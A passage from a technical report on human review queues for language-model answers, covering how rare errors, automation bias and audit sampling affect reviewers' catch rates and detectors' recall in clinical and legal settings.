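Psychologists have studied how rarity affects visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag. Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare.

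*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much stronger evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't measurably change. Under the standard model of such decisions, a reader who catches 93 percent of errors and wrongly rejects 7 percent of correct answers could become cautious enough to catch only 70 percent of errors, while wrongly rejecting fewer than 1 percent of correct answers. A manager who counted only complaints about needless corrections could mistake this for an improvement.

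The effect is well established in the laboratory, but its size in a review queue is uncertain. Early experiments with radiologists gave mixed results. In studies of face matching and road hazards, the effect appeared only when participants were told after each trial whether they had been right, and across the whole meta-analysis this feedback made the shift larger. Reviewers seldom get such feedback, because nobody tells them when they have approved a wrong answer. Smaller studies also reported larger shifts, which can happen when journals favour striking results. In most of the experiments, 2 to 5 percent of images contained a target, whereas 28 percent of the answers in the example queue are wrong. Searching an image is also a different task from checking a statement about a drug.

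Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slower responses and working in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and that they also increased false alarms. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the misses to lapses of attention, based on an experiment with 60 members of the public. If that holds for reviewers, shorter sessions may help more than stricter instructions.

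Frequent false alarms make errors a smaller share of the queue. They could also teach reviewers to dismiss flags without looking, but direct evidence of that for language-model output is thin. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* found a precision of 56.5 percent on 800 consecutive reports. It also found that review with the tool was faster than proofreading without it, but the difference in speed doesn't show whether the readers grew careless.

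A false alarm can also lead a reviewer to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease consultations, cites a study in which erroneous alerts from prescribing software increased prescribing errors overall. If reviewers replaced 2 percent of the 180 correct answers in the example queue with wrong ones, they would add three or four errors to the 44 that already reach users.

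### Trust in the model's answer

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) defines automation bias as the tendency to favour suggestions from automated systems even when they are wrong. Several randomised trials have measured it in doctors who received wrong output from a language model.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician. One group received error-free recommendations. The other group's recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases,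 and its diagnostic scores were 14 percentage points lower after adjustment. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. The trial had no group without recommendations, so the 14 points combine the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, came closer to measuring a catch rate. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with scans, and randomly assigned them to work alone or with output from GPT-4 in one of three formats. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis in 25 to 31 percent of cases if they saw a plain answer, and in 30 percent if they saw step-by-step reasoning. When radiologists saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses and the top one was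 wrong, they gave that diagnosis in 63 to 80 percent of cases.

Some radiologists would have made the same mistakes unaided, and GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format. Even so, the result for ranked lists matters for queue design, because a detector already produces alternative answers that a team might show to reviewers in order of votes. Spitzer and colleagues didn't test sampled answers, so a team should try such a display on known errors before adopting it.

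Experience gives reviewers some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from about 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were always right, to build trust, so the setting resembles a queue whose reviewers have grown used to an accurate model.

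A warning attached to each case may help reviewers. In a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, three of which were wrong. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95 percent interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so the traffic light's separate effect is unknown. The result suggests that reviewers should see why the system flagged an answer.

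These trials probably understate how carefully people work in a review queue. Their participants used the advice to reach a diagnosis, whereas a reviewer knows the answer is suspect and is looking for a mistake. Ordinary practice may also differ from a trial with planted errors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between the clinical notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help and those of doctors who didn't. That is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't measure how often doctors caught wrong advice.

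A study of clinical trial protocols shows how little a review can add. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026) asked each of 13 research coordinators to extract details from two of these long documents, one from scratch and the other by correcting an AI system's draft. A language model scored the results against reference answers. The study also gives the system's scores without human correction, so all three approaches can be compared.

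| Type of information | AI draft alone | AI draft after review | Person without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse events | 78% | 76% | 46% |
| General information | 76% | 80% | 74% |
| Who may join the trial | 78% | 94% | 97% |
| Treatments | 69% | 67% | 56% |
| Site requirements | 46% | 50% | 49% |
| Schedule of visits | 71% | 69% | 66% |

The reviewed drafts cover only 7 to 11 tasks per row, on a random selection of the protocols, so differences of a few points mean little. Review clearly improved the draft only for the eligibility rules, the one row where people working alone did much better than the system. Those rules usually appear in one list that a coordinator can compare with the draft, while details of adverse events are scattered through the document. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify.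 Showing reviewers the relevant passage alongside the answer should therefore raise the catch rate more than telling them to be vigilant.

### When an answer has no flag

A pharmacist who knows that a detector screens every answer may assume that an unflagged answer is safe. Researchers call this complacency. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites work by Parasuraman and Manzey that attributes both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention. *Black Box Warning* quotes a similar argument from aviation research, that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information.

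The trials above don't show whether a missing flag has this effect. Qazi and colleagues gave every case in one group a traffic light, but even with an average gain, participants may have done worse on wrong answers that got a green light. A direct test would show professionals the same wrong answers with and without the message that a detector had found no problem.

The possible harm depends on how people checked answers before. Suppose users notice 20 percent of the wrong answers they receive. They would catch 6 of the 30 unflagged errors, or 3 if the missing flag made them half as likely to notice an error. That loss is small compared with the 56 errors that reviewers correct. But suppose the organisation previously had someone check every answer, and that person caught 80 percent of the errors. It corrected 80 errors then, and it corrects 56 if staff now check only flagged answers. At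 a minimum, the system should mark unflagged answers as "not reviewed", so that nobody mistakes a low disagreement score for a human check.

### Why the queue can't measure its own recall

The example queue's records cover only the 250 flagged answers, so they aren't enough to calculate the detector's recall. Even if reviewers recognised all 70 wrong answers among those flagged, recall would be 100 percent if the 750 unflagged answers contained no errors, 70 percent if they contained 30 and 35 percent if they contained 130. Complaints don't solve the problem, because users report only the errors they notice, and the self-consistent errors that the detector missed may also look plausible to users.

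The records also understate precision when reviewers miss errors. If 250 flags contain 70 errors and reviewers catch 80 percent of them, the records would include only 56, and measured precision would be 22 percent instead of 28. If measured precision fell over several months, a team couldn't tell from the records whether the model had improved or the reviewers had grown tired.

### Auditing the unflagged answers

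An audit sample lets the team estimate how many errors the detector missed. The team chooses a period and a sample size in advance, and a program draws that many unflagged answers from the period at random. Experts check each answer against the evidence without seeing its disagreement score. They record every error and send the user a correction, since the user has already received the answer. Lawyers use a similar method to check discarded documents in litigation.

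If the queue contained F wrong answers, and the audit finds m errors in s of the U unflagged answers, the estimated recall of the detector is:

$$\hat r=\frac{F}{F+U\,\dfrac{m}{s}}$$

Suppose the team audits 100 of the 750 unflagged answers and finds 4 wrong. It would then estimate about 30 missed errors and a recall of 70 percent, but this estimate is imprecise because it depends on only four errors. An exact 95 percent interval for the error rate among unflagged answers runs from 1.1 to 9.9 percent, which corresponds to between 8 and 74 missed errors and a recall of roughly 48 to 90 percent.

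At six minutes an answer, those 100 checks take ten hours, in addition to the 25 hours for the queue. Pooling several periods narrows the interval without adding to the weekly work. If the team repeated the audit on four batches of 1,000 answers and found 16 errors in 400 checks, the interval for recall would narrow to about 59 to 80 percent. Pooling makes sense only if the model, the questions and the reviewers stayed the same throughout.

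The selection must be random, as with a partly labelled test set. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which physicians rated 356 of 7,545 AI-drafted notes for errors. A random sample of that size would give a usable confidence interval, but if physicians chose which notes to rate, they might pick mostly notes that were quick to rate, or mostly those that already looked wrong.

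Auditors miss errors too. If auditors and queue reviewers both catch 80 percent, the team records 56 errors in the queue and estimates 24 outside it on average. The estimate of the detector's recall is still correct at 56/80, or 70 percent, because both counts are low by the same proportion, but the estimated total of 80 errors is too low. However, only 4 percent of unflagged answers are wrong, so the rare-target effect could make auditors less likely than reviewers to notice errors. If auditors caught only 60 percent, the team would estimate 18 errors outside the queue and a recall of 76 percent, which is too high.

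Mixing the audit sample into the ordinary queue, without showing which answers were flagged, reduces this bias. The reviewers then read 350 answers, 74 of them wrong, and have no reason to check the audited ones less carefully.

The team can measure the reviewers' catch rate by adding answers it knows are wrong to the same queue. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 such answers, the estimate is 80 percent, with an interval from 66 to 90. Real past errors are better than invented ones, which may be easier to spot. The system must keep all planted answers from reaching users. Multiplying the lower ends of the two intervals, and then the upper ends, gives a cautious range for system recall of 32 to 81 percent.

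### A clean sample of 24

The protocol study by Babaeipour and colleagues shows how easily a small audit can reassure researchers. They used a review queue to build the study's reference answers. For each detail, GPT-5 read the protocol and three candidate answers, chose or wrote a final answer, and gave its confidence from 0 to 100. Two experts split the 40 lowest-confidence decisions between them, with one reviewer per decision, and upheld 35. Both experts also checked 24 decisions drawn at random from the rest and upheld all of them. The researchers estimate from these results that their reference answers are about as accurate as fully manual double-blind annotation.

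A clean sample of 24 is too small to rule out an error rate of nearly 12 percent among the remaining decisions. If their true error rate were p, the chance of drawing 24 correct ones would be (1 − p)²⁴, which stays above 5 percent until p reaches 11.7 percent. In the running example, the 750 unflagged answers could still contain as many as 88 errors after a clean audit of 24, and recall could be as low as 44 percent.

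The results don't firmly show that low confidence pointed to errors, either. If the five overturned decisions had been distributed at random among the 64 that experts checked, all five would have been in the low-confidence group about 9 percent of the time. An upheld decision could also still be wrong. GPT-5 wrote a justification for every choice, and experts who read the justification before forming their own view may have deferred to it, as the physicians in the trials did.

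The study used the model's reported confidence as its signal, not agreement between samples, so it provides little evidence about self-consistency detectors. Its design is still worth copying on a larger scale, because the study checked a random sample of the cases that the signal would not have flagged.

### When to recalibrate

A threshold depends on measurements of the detector and the reviewers, and the team has to repeat them when either changes. In the protocol study, average accuracy rose from 69.6 to 87.8 percent after the researchers changed the models, the prompts and how the system looked up passages. If these graded scores were shares of correct answers, then with recall at 70 percent and the false alarm rate at 20 percent, precision would fall from about 60 to 33 percent, and reviewers would see errors about half as often. Recall may well change too, so the team needs newly labelled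 answers and a new threshold whenever the model or prompt changes.

A change in case mix, such as a new hospital ward or a new area of law, calls for a fresh audit even if the software is the same. New instructions to reviewers don't change the detector's scores, but they do change the catch rate, which is an input to the cost rule for the threshold. For instance, telling reviewers to withhold any answer they can't confirm should raise both the catch rate and the number of correct answers they withhold. The instruction may also change what they record as wrong, in which case the team shouldn't pool old and new audits.

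Suppliers sometimes update a model without notice, so the team should also track the share of answers that the detector flags, which requires no labels. This share can change only slightly even when recall drops sharply. In the earlier example of a model update, recall fell from 70 to 48 percent, but the share of flagged answers fell only from 25 to 21 percent, and a manager could easily have mistaken the shorter queue for a good sign.

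After any of these changes, the usual audit may be too small to reveal a problem. Suppose the error rate among unflagged answers doubles from 4 to 8 percent, and the team investigates whenever it finds seven or more errors in 100 audited answers. The team would miss the doubling about 30 percent of the time. If the rate had stayed at 4 percent, about one audit in nine would still lead to an unnecessary investigation.

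## Whether benchmark results hold in clinical review

Researchers often test detectors on medical exam questions, which are short and have one agreed answer. A hospital's review queue may contain summaries of long records, draft notes with facts missing, and decisions on which doctors would disagree. An error in one of these can be trivial or fatal, whereas all wrong answers on an exam count the same.

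### From exam questions to emergency records

Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, ran ten open models on 1,810 exam-style questions from eleven specialties. They sampled ten answers to each question and computed the entropy of the options chosen. This score did better overall than token probabilities or the model's stated confidence, but its reliability varied by specialty. In paediatrics, DeepSeek-R1 70B was the most accurate model, at about 89 percent, but its scores matched its error rate less closely than those of Llama 3.1 70B, which was about 85 percent accurate. A hospital that calibrates its scores on cardiology questions therefore can't assume the same score will correspond to the same error rate in paediatrics.

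The exam format also affects the disagreement between samples. Testoni and Calixto shuffled the four options before each sample to offset any preference for a position, so some of the disagreement may have come from the shuffling. Free-text answers don't have this source of disagreement because they have no options to shuffle.

The best evidence on how far such results carry over comes from Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering*. They registered their plan before running the experiments on seven open models. The paper is a preprint under open review at the journal JMIR AI until 12 October 2026, so its results are provisional. The researchers sampled ten answers to each question and measured how well the entropy of the answers separated wrong from correct ones. The last column of the table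 shows how much accuracy rose when the system withheld the half of its answers with the most disagreement.

| Task | AUROC (95% interval) | Gain in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| LongHealth: questions about long patient records | 0.73 (0.70–0.75) | 10.2 |
| BioASQ: biomedical research questions | 0.69 (0.65–0.72) | 10.3 |
| PubMedQA: questions about research abstracts | 0.58 (0.56–0.60) | 4.9 |
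| MIMIC-IV-ED: where an emergency patient should go next | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 4.3 |

Phillips and colleagues' averages for semantic entropy, 0.76 on BioASQ and 0.70 on medical exam questions, are close to the top two rows. Results on the emergency decisions, the task nearest to clinical work, are much closer to chance. If the scores of wrong and correct answers followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 70 percent of errors would flag about 37 percent of correct answers on LongHealth and 62 percent on the emergency task. The detector in the running example flags 20 percent of correct answers.

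The gains from abstention look more useful than they would be in a review queue. Withholding half of 1,000 answers means 500 reviews. A gain of 10.2 points means that those reviews would include about 50 more errors than 500 random ones, and a gain of 4.3 points means about 20 more. If g is the gain and π the error rate, recall at this review load is:

$$r=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{g}{2\pi}$$

If 30 percent of answers were wrong, recall would be 67 percent on LongHealth and 57 percent on the emergency task. Reviewing a random half of the answers would catch 50 percent of the errors.

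### Why disagreement found fewer errors in emergency cases

Eryılmaz and colleagues attribute the difference between tasks to how arbitrary the errors were. On LongHealth, the rate of agreement between samples was 0.94 when the answer was correct and 0.77 when it was wrong. On the emergency task, the rates were 0.83 and 0.79. A detector can only use the gap between these rates, which was 0.17 on LongHealth and 0.04 on the emergency task.

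The researchers conclude that disagreement can't detect confident, reproducible errors, and the unanimous errors on Wang's financial questions support that. Their figures also suggest a second cause. Wrong answers were almost as variable on the emergency task as on LongHealth, and most of the gap between wrong and correct answers closed because correct answers became less stable. A hospital using this detector for emergency decisions would therefore have problems with both false alarms and missed errors, and drawing more samples would solve neither.

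One would expect correct answers to be unstable when the decision is a close call. Two doctors could reasonably disagree about whether to admit a patient with chest pain, and if the reference answer is simply where the patient went, it may depend on facts missing from the model's input. Some of the "errors" would then be defensible decisions. Record length doesn't seem to be the obstacle, since the task with long records had the highest AUROC.

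Taking a majority vote over the same ten samples changed accuracy by only 0.15 points. Elaborate prompts didn't reliably help either. In 176 comparisons with a plain prompt, they did significantly better in 52 and significantly worse in 54. A team with a budget for ten samples per question would gain more by measuring how much the samples disagree than by voting.

On some clinical tasks, a model's answers hardly vary between runs. *LLM-Assisted Interpretation of Kinematic Gait Data in Children with Cerebral Palsy* describes a pilot in which a model read measurements of how eight children walked and recommended surgery. Over three runs, it was inconsistent on one decision out of 320. A detector based on those runs could have flagged only that decision, however many of the other 319 were wrong. The researchers suggest that the model was so consistent because they gave it extracted features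 rather than the full walking pattern.

Other studies measure consistency by rewording the question rather than by resampling. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) found that a model could be "reliably wrong", giving the same incorrect answer to every version of a clinical question. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that consistency was linked to repeated medical mistakes only when they compared different models. Within one model, consistency didn't predict which medical concepts it would get wrong. A hospital could use such a measure to compare suppliers, but not to choose which answers to review.

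### Flagging sentences in radiology reports

A single operating point is easier to see in radiology. *RadFlag* (Zhang, Sambara and colleagues, 2024) adapted sentence-by-sentence comparison to models that write reports from chest X-rays. The model writes one report at a low temperature and ten more at a higher one. GPT-4 then counts how many of the ten support each sentence of the first report, and the system flags sentences with too little support.

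The researchers chose the threshold by conformal risk control, aiming to keep correct sentences that were flagged to at most 5 percent of all sentences. For the model MedVersa, this meant flagging any sentence that fewer than six of the ten reports supported. On 1,428 test sentences, 522 of them wrong, the system flagged 147 wrong sentences and 54 correct ones. Its precision was 73 percent and its recall 28 percent, and it flagged 6 percent of the correct sentences. For a second model, RaDialog, precision was 71 percent and recall 24 percent.

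Zhang and colleagues achieved the high precision they aimed for, but this threshold missed 375 of the 522 wrong sentences. A stricter setting raised precision from 73 to 82 percent and cut recall to 16 percent. Much of that 73 percent also reflects how often MedVersa was wrong, since flagging sentences at random would have had a precision of 37 percent.

The breakdown by type of finding shows how easily precision can mislead. Zhang and colleagues describe performance as strong on devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, and weaker on the pleura, the lining of the lungs. These are the rates implied by their counts.

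| Finding | Sentences wrong | Recall | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | 77% | 38% | 21% | 86% |
| Lungs | 38% | 20% | 7% | 62% |
| Pleura | 18% | 13% | 2% | 56% |

Precision was high for devices because more than three quarters of the sentences about them were wrong. The detector flagged wrong sentences about devices at less than twice the rate of correct ones, but it flagged wrong sentences about the pleura at about six times the rate of correct ones. If errors were equally common in both groups, flags on the pleura would be more precise. The ratio for the pleura is uncertain because the detector flagged only nine wrong and seven correct sentences about it.

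Flagging whole reports left many errors in the unflagged ones. Of 208 MedVersa reports, 57 had at least two flagged sentences. These contained an average of 4.2 wrong sentences each, but the other 151 averaged 1.9. A radiologist who read only those 57 reports would see about 45 percent of the wrong sentences.

The labels are another reason to doubt the results. GPT-4 counted the supporting reports and also decided which sentences were wrong by comparing them with a radiologist's report. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that its mistakes in the two roles could coincide and inflate the results. Clinicians agreed with GPT-4's labels on 84 percent of 547 sentences.

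### When the model ignores the image

A model that reads images can give the same wrong answer repeatedly because it relies on what reports usually say. Liao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *UniVRSE*, try to expose such answers by adding noise to the image. If the model's answers hardly change when it can barely see the picture, they probably didn't depend on the picture. The method groups sampled answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, and estimates the probability of each meaning c for the original image x and the noisy copy x′. It then combines them:

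$$P_{\text{dis}}(c)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(2P(c\mid x)-P(c\mid x')\big)$$

The softmax function turns the results into probabilities, and the disagreement score is their entropy. Suppose 90 percent of the answers to the original image report a fracture and 10 percent don't. If the noisy image gives the same split, the score is 0.62. If the noisy image gives an even split, the score is lower, at 0.45, because the answer evidently depended on the image.

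The formula fails where reviewers most need it. If every sample from both images reports a fracture, there is only one meaning, with probability one, so the score is zero. If the samples all agree on the original image but split evenly on the noisy one, the score is 0.37. The method would therefore treat the answer that ignored the image completely as the safer of the two.

Liao and colleagues compared their method with semantic entropy and RadFlag's agreement score on three medical models. The table gives each method's AUROC, averaged over the models. The first four datasets contain questions about images, and the last two contain reports, which the researchers split into single claims.

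| Dataset | RadFlag | Semantic entropy | UniVRSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| SLAKE (radiology) | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Path-VQA (pathology) | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| MIMIC-Diff-VQA (chest X-rays) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| IU-Xray (reports) | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| CheXpertPlus (reports) | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

UniVRSE beat semantic entropy in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, by about 0.02 on average. Results differed far more between datasets than between the two methods. A hospital that judged UniVRSE by VQA-RAD, which has 200 test questions, would expect much better results than it would get on MIMIC-Diff-VQA, which has 7,908. A language model produced the labels here too, and the paper reports areas under the curve but no precision or recall at a threshold.

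Even strict filtering can let many wrong answers through. *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* (2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 706 questions about medical images and rejected those with an entropy above 0.3. This released 334 answers from GPT-4o, of which 24 percent were wrong, and 499 from GPT-4.1, of which 36 percent were wrong. The filter improved accuracy significantly, and the paper concludes that it detects hallucinations reliably. However, a hospital that released these answers without review would send out about 80 wrong ones from GPT-4o and 180 from GPT-4.1.

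### Precision when wrong sentences are rare

Draft clinical notes contain far fewer false statements than the radiology reports did. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write 450 notes from 25 transcripts of primary-care consultations, using 18 set-ups. Two doctors checked every sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. Of the 12,999 sentences, 191 (1.47 percent) contained a hallucination, meaning something that the transcript didn't support.

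The study of consultation notes didn't test a detector, but the precision formula can estimate what a reviewer would see. A detector with the recall and false alarm rate of the running example would have a precision of 5 percent. With RadFlag's rates on MedVersa, precision would fall from 73 to 6.6 percent. The detector would flag about 54 of the 191 hallucinations and about 760 correct sentences, so a reviewer would read 15 flagged sentences for each hallucination. RadFlag's rates on consultation notes could be better or worse than these, because chest X-ray reports are a different task.

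The 1.47 percent rate is an average over very different prompts. Splitting each transcript into separate facts before writing the note produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, while the last of a series of structured prompts produced 3. If the notes were of average length, the error rates were about 7.5 and 0.4 percent. At those error rates, a detector with RadFlag's true and false positive rates would have precisions of 28 and 2 percent.

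Many hallucinations do little harm. Asgari and colleagues classed 84 of the 191 as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. If the detector caught major and minor hallucinations at the same rate, only about 24 of its roughly 820 flags, or 3 percent, would be for major ones. Major hallucinations were most common in the treatment plan section of the note, which could justify a lower threshold for sentences in that section.

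### Whether resampling can reveal an omission

The doctors also looked for relevant facts that the notes left out. Of 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, 1,712 were missing from the notes, an omission rate of 3.45 percent. This can't be compared directly with the 1.47 percent hallucination rate, which is a share of note sentences. The notes averaged 3.8 omissions and 0.4 hallucinations each.

Asgari and colleagues found that 44 percent of hallucinations were major, compared with 17 percent of omissions, and concluded that hallucinations are more likely to harm patients. That is true of a single error, but omissions were so much more common that 286 of them were major, over three times the number of major hallucinations. A detector that checked only the statements in the notes would miss 77 percent of the major errors, even if it caught every major hallucination.

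SelfCheckGPT and RadFlag both score the sentences of the served text, so they can't score a fact that the text omits. In principle, a team could reverse the comparison by listing the facts in the extra samples and checking whether the served note contains each one. If eight of ten samples mentioned a penicillin allergy and the served note didn't, the system would flag the note. This could catch facts that the model left out by chance. But if the model mentioned the allergy only 5 percent of the time, all ten samples would omit it 60 percent of the time, and if the model never mentioned it, more samples wouldn't help. Minor details that appear in some samples but not others would also cause false alarms. No one appears to have published a test of this reversed comparison.

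The prompt experiments suggest that many omissions aren't due to chance. On the same 25 transcripts, better instructions reduced major omissions from 61 to none over four versions of one set-up. The earlier instructions evidently led the model to leave out certain facts, and resampling with them would probably have repeated many of the omissions.

Asking a second model whether anything is missing doesn't work well either. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built pairs of clinical notes that differed by one error and gave them to language models with the transcript. Across eight judge setups, the models scored the flawed note below the intact one 79 to 94 percent of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50 to 63 percent when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50 percent. Combining several votes from the judge didn't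 produce usable detection. Fox and colleagues argue that an open question about missing facts gives the model nothing definite to check.

Listing the facts in the transcript and then looking for each one in the note helped. One version caught 25 percent of notes with an omission and raised false alarms on 2.7 percent of complete notes. Another caught 37 percent, with false alarms on 6.2 percent. If a fifth of the notes in a queue had an omission, precision would be about 69 and 60 percent, so the flags would be worth reading, but most omissions would be missed. Both versions failed when a fact missing from one part of the note appeared in another. Fox works for Composo, a software company, so independent replication would make the results more convincing.

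A long hospital record contains too many facts for a summary to include them all, so an omission detector has to decide which ones matter. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences of a record doctors had covered in their own summaries. For a new summary, the model selects the 100 sentences it ranks as most important, and a language model checks whether the summary covers each one. Two clinicians reviewed the top ten suspected omissions for each of 25 admissions. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of the ten, a precision of 56 percent by this lenient standard. The average was 3.3 when a language model judged importance instead. Nobody listed all the omissions, so recall is unknown.

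### Disputed reference answers

Clinicians often disagree about what a summary should contain. In the work of Lin and colleagues, two internal medicine doctors agreed at a kappa of 0.65 on the easier question of whether sentences from a record appeared in a summary. *Extrinsically-Focused Evaluation of Omissions in Medical Summarization* (2023) points out that a checker can compare a hallucination with the source, while deciding which omissions are errors requires judgement.

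*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found six omissions and one fabrication in 50 drafts of discharge notes. Six physicians had each written notes by hand for the six cases with omissions, and in 21 of those 36 notes the physician had left out the same item. A test set could count all six omissions as errors, yet a reviewer might add nothing to most of those drafts. The fabrication was more clearly an error. It described a splint and dressing that nobody had applied, and five of the six physicians removed it.

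Reference notes written by clinicians can be poor answer keys too. Fox and colleagues compared 98 such notes from two public collections with the transcripts of the same consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The notes averaged 10.7 discrepancies in one collection and 7.1 in the other, most commonly missing facts. A benchmark that scored a model against these notes could mark it wrong for recording something the patient did say. Asgari and colleagues used transcripts from the first collection but avoided this problem by checking the model's notes against the transcripts themselves.

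Judgements of harm are even less consistent without written criteria. Fox and colleagues measured a kappa of only 0.18 between two language models that graded the severity of the same missing details. Another pair of models, given a written rubric, reached 0.66. A hospital that ranks its queue by severity needs such a rubric before it compares detectors, or the ranking will depend on the grader.

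### Choosing which cancer patients to review

*Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (Oni, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to a working clinical queue, though it didn't use resampling. It simulated the review of 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. Researchers who study the disease need to know how many lines of therapy, or distinct stages of treatment, each patient has had. GPT-5-mini read every treatment history and decided at each change of drugs whether a new line had begun. Clinicians had already settled the correct answers for an earlier study.

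The method estimates how likely a decision is to be wrong from how often clinicians have overturned similar ones. If they have checked n decisions of the same kind and overturned e of them, the estimate is:

$$\hat p=\frac{e+4\pi_t}{n+4}$$

Here π_t is a starting estimate based on how consistently clinicians treat that kind of change. If π_t is 50 percent and clinicians have overturned 1 of 16 similar decisions, the updated estimate is 3/20, or 15 percent. For each patient, the system multiplies together the probabilities that each decision is correct, and it sends the patients with the lowest products to review. It also adds clinicians' corrections to the model's prompt as examples.

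The simulation measured how many patients clinicians had to review so that at most 5 percent of all patients were left unreviewed with at least one wrong decision. The table gives averages over 100 random groups of 100 patients.

| How patients were chosen for review | Share reviewed |
|---|---|
| At random | 81.9% |
| Lowest confidence reported by the model | 62.2% |
| Clinicians' past corrections | 44.6% |
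| Perfect knowledge of which patients had errors | 29.8% |

In the full group of 136 patients, the method based on corrections needed 63 reviews and the one based on the model's own confidence needed 84. The model rated its confidence at 8 or more out of 10 for 96 percent of its decisions, so the ratings did little to distinguish between patients.

The simulation could stop review at 44.6 percent of patients because it had the correct answers. A hospital would have to rely on the method's own estimate of the remaining error, which typically fell to 5 percent only after clinicians had reviewed 56 percent of patients. By then the true error was 2.1 percent, so the estimate was cautious but led to extra review. With the model's reported confidence, the estimate reached 5 percent after 84 percent of patients had been reviewed.

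Oni and colleagues didn't test self-consistency, so their results don't show how it would compare, but the pattern of errors gives some reason to doubt that it would do as well. Changes involving a stem-cell transplant made up 9 percent of all changes but 34 percent of the errors. The right answer depended on whether doctors had planned the transplant from the start or turned to it after a relapse, and the records often didn't include this. A model might give different answers when resampled on such cases, which a detector would pick up, or it might apply the written rule the same way every time, producing errors that past corrections could expose but resampling could not.

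### Evidence from deployed systems

A limited search found no reported recall for a sampling-based detector deployed prospectively in health care. The studies above used stored questions, images and records. Researchers who examined products in use measured the errors rather than a detector's ability to find them. Fox and colleagues cite their own census of three commercial systems that write clinical notes. They ran 142 consultations through each system and found at least one verified failure in 31 percent of 565 notes. Auditors of unflagged notes could count omissions only if they also read the transcript or record.

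## Whether benchmark results hold in legal review

Law firms use language models to sort documents for disclosure in litigation, and to write legal research and drafts. A review queue could serve either job, but the errors differ. A model that sorts documents may misclassify one, which a lawyer can usually catch by reading it. A model that writes a memo may cite a case that doesn't exist or misstate what a real case decided. A reviewer can catch the invented case by looking up the citation, but has to read the court's opinion to catch the misstatement.

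### Recall targets and the discard pile

In American litigation, each side must hand over the documents that the other side's requests cover. In technology-assisted review, lawyers mark some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and software learns from those decisions how to rank the rest. With continuous active learning, the lawyers read the highest-ranked documents next and the software relearns from each decision, until relevant documents become scarce. Recall in this field means the share of relevant documents that the review finds, not the share of errors that a detector flags.

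The acceptable recall depends on the case, because courts weigh the burden of further review against the value of what it would find. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools* noted in January 2021 that no organisation had set standards for the process or certified particular tools. The parties can negotiate a procedure, or a judge can impose one. eDiscovery Today's *Validation Protocol in In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2025) describes a 2018 court order that covered the whole workflow, including how to validate the result.

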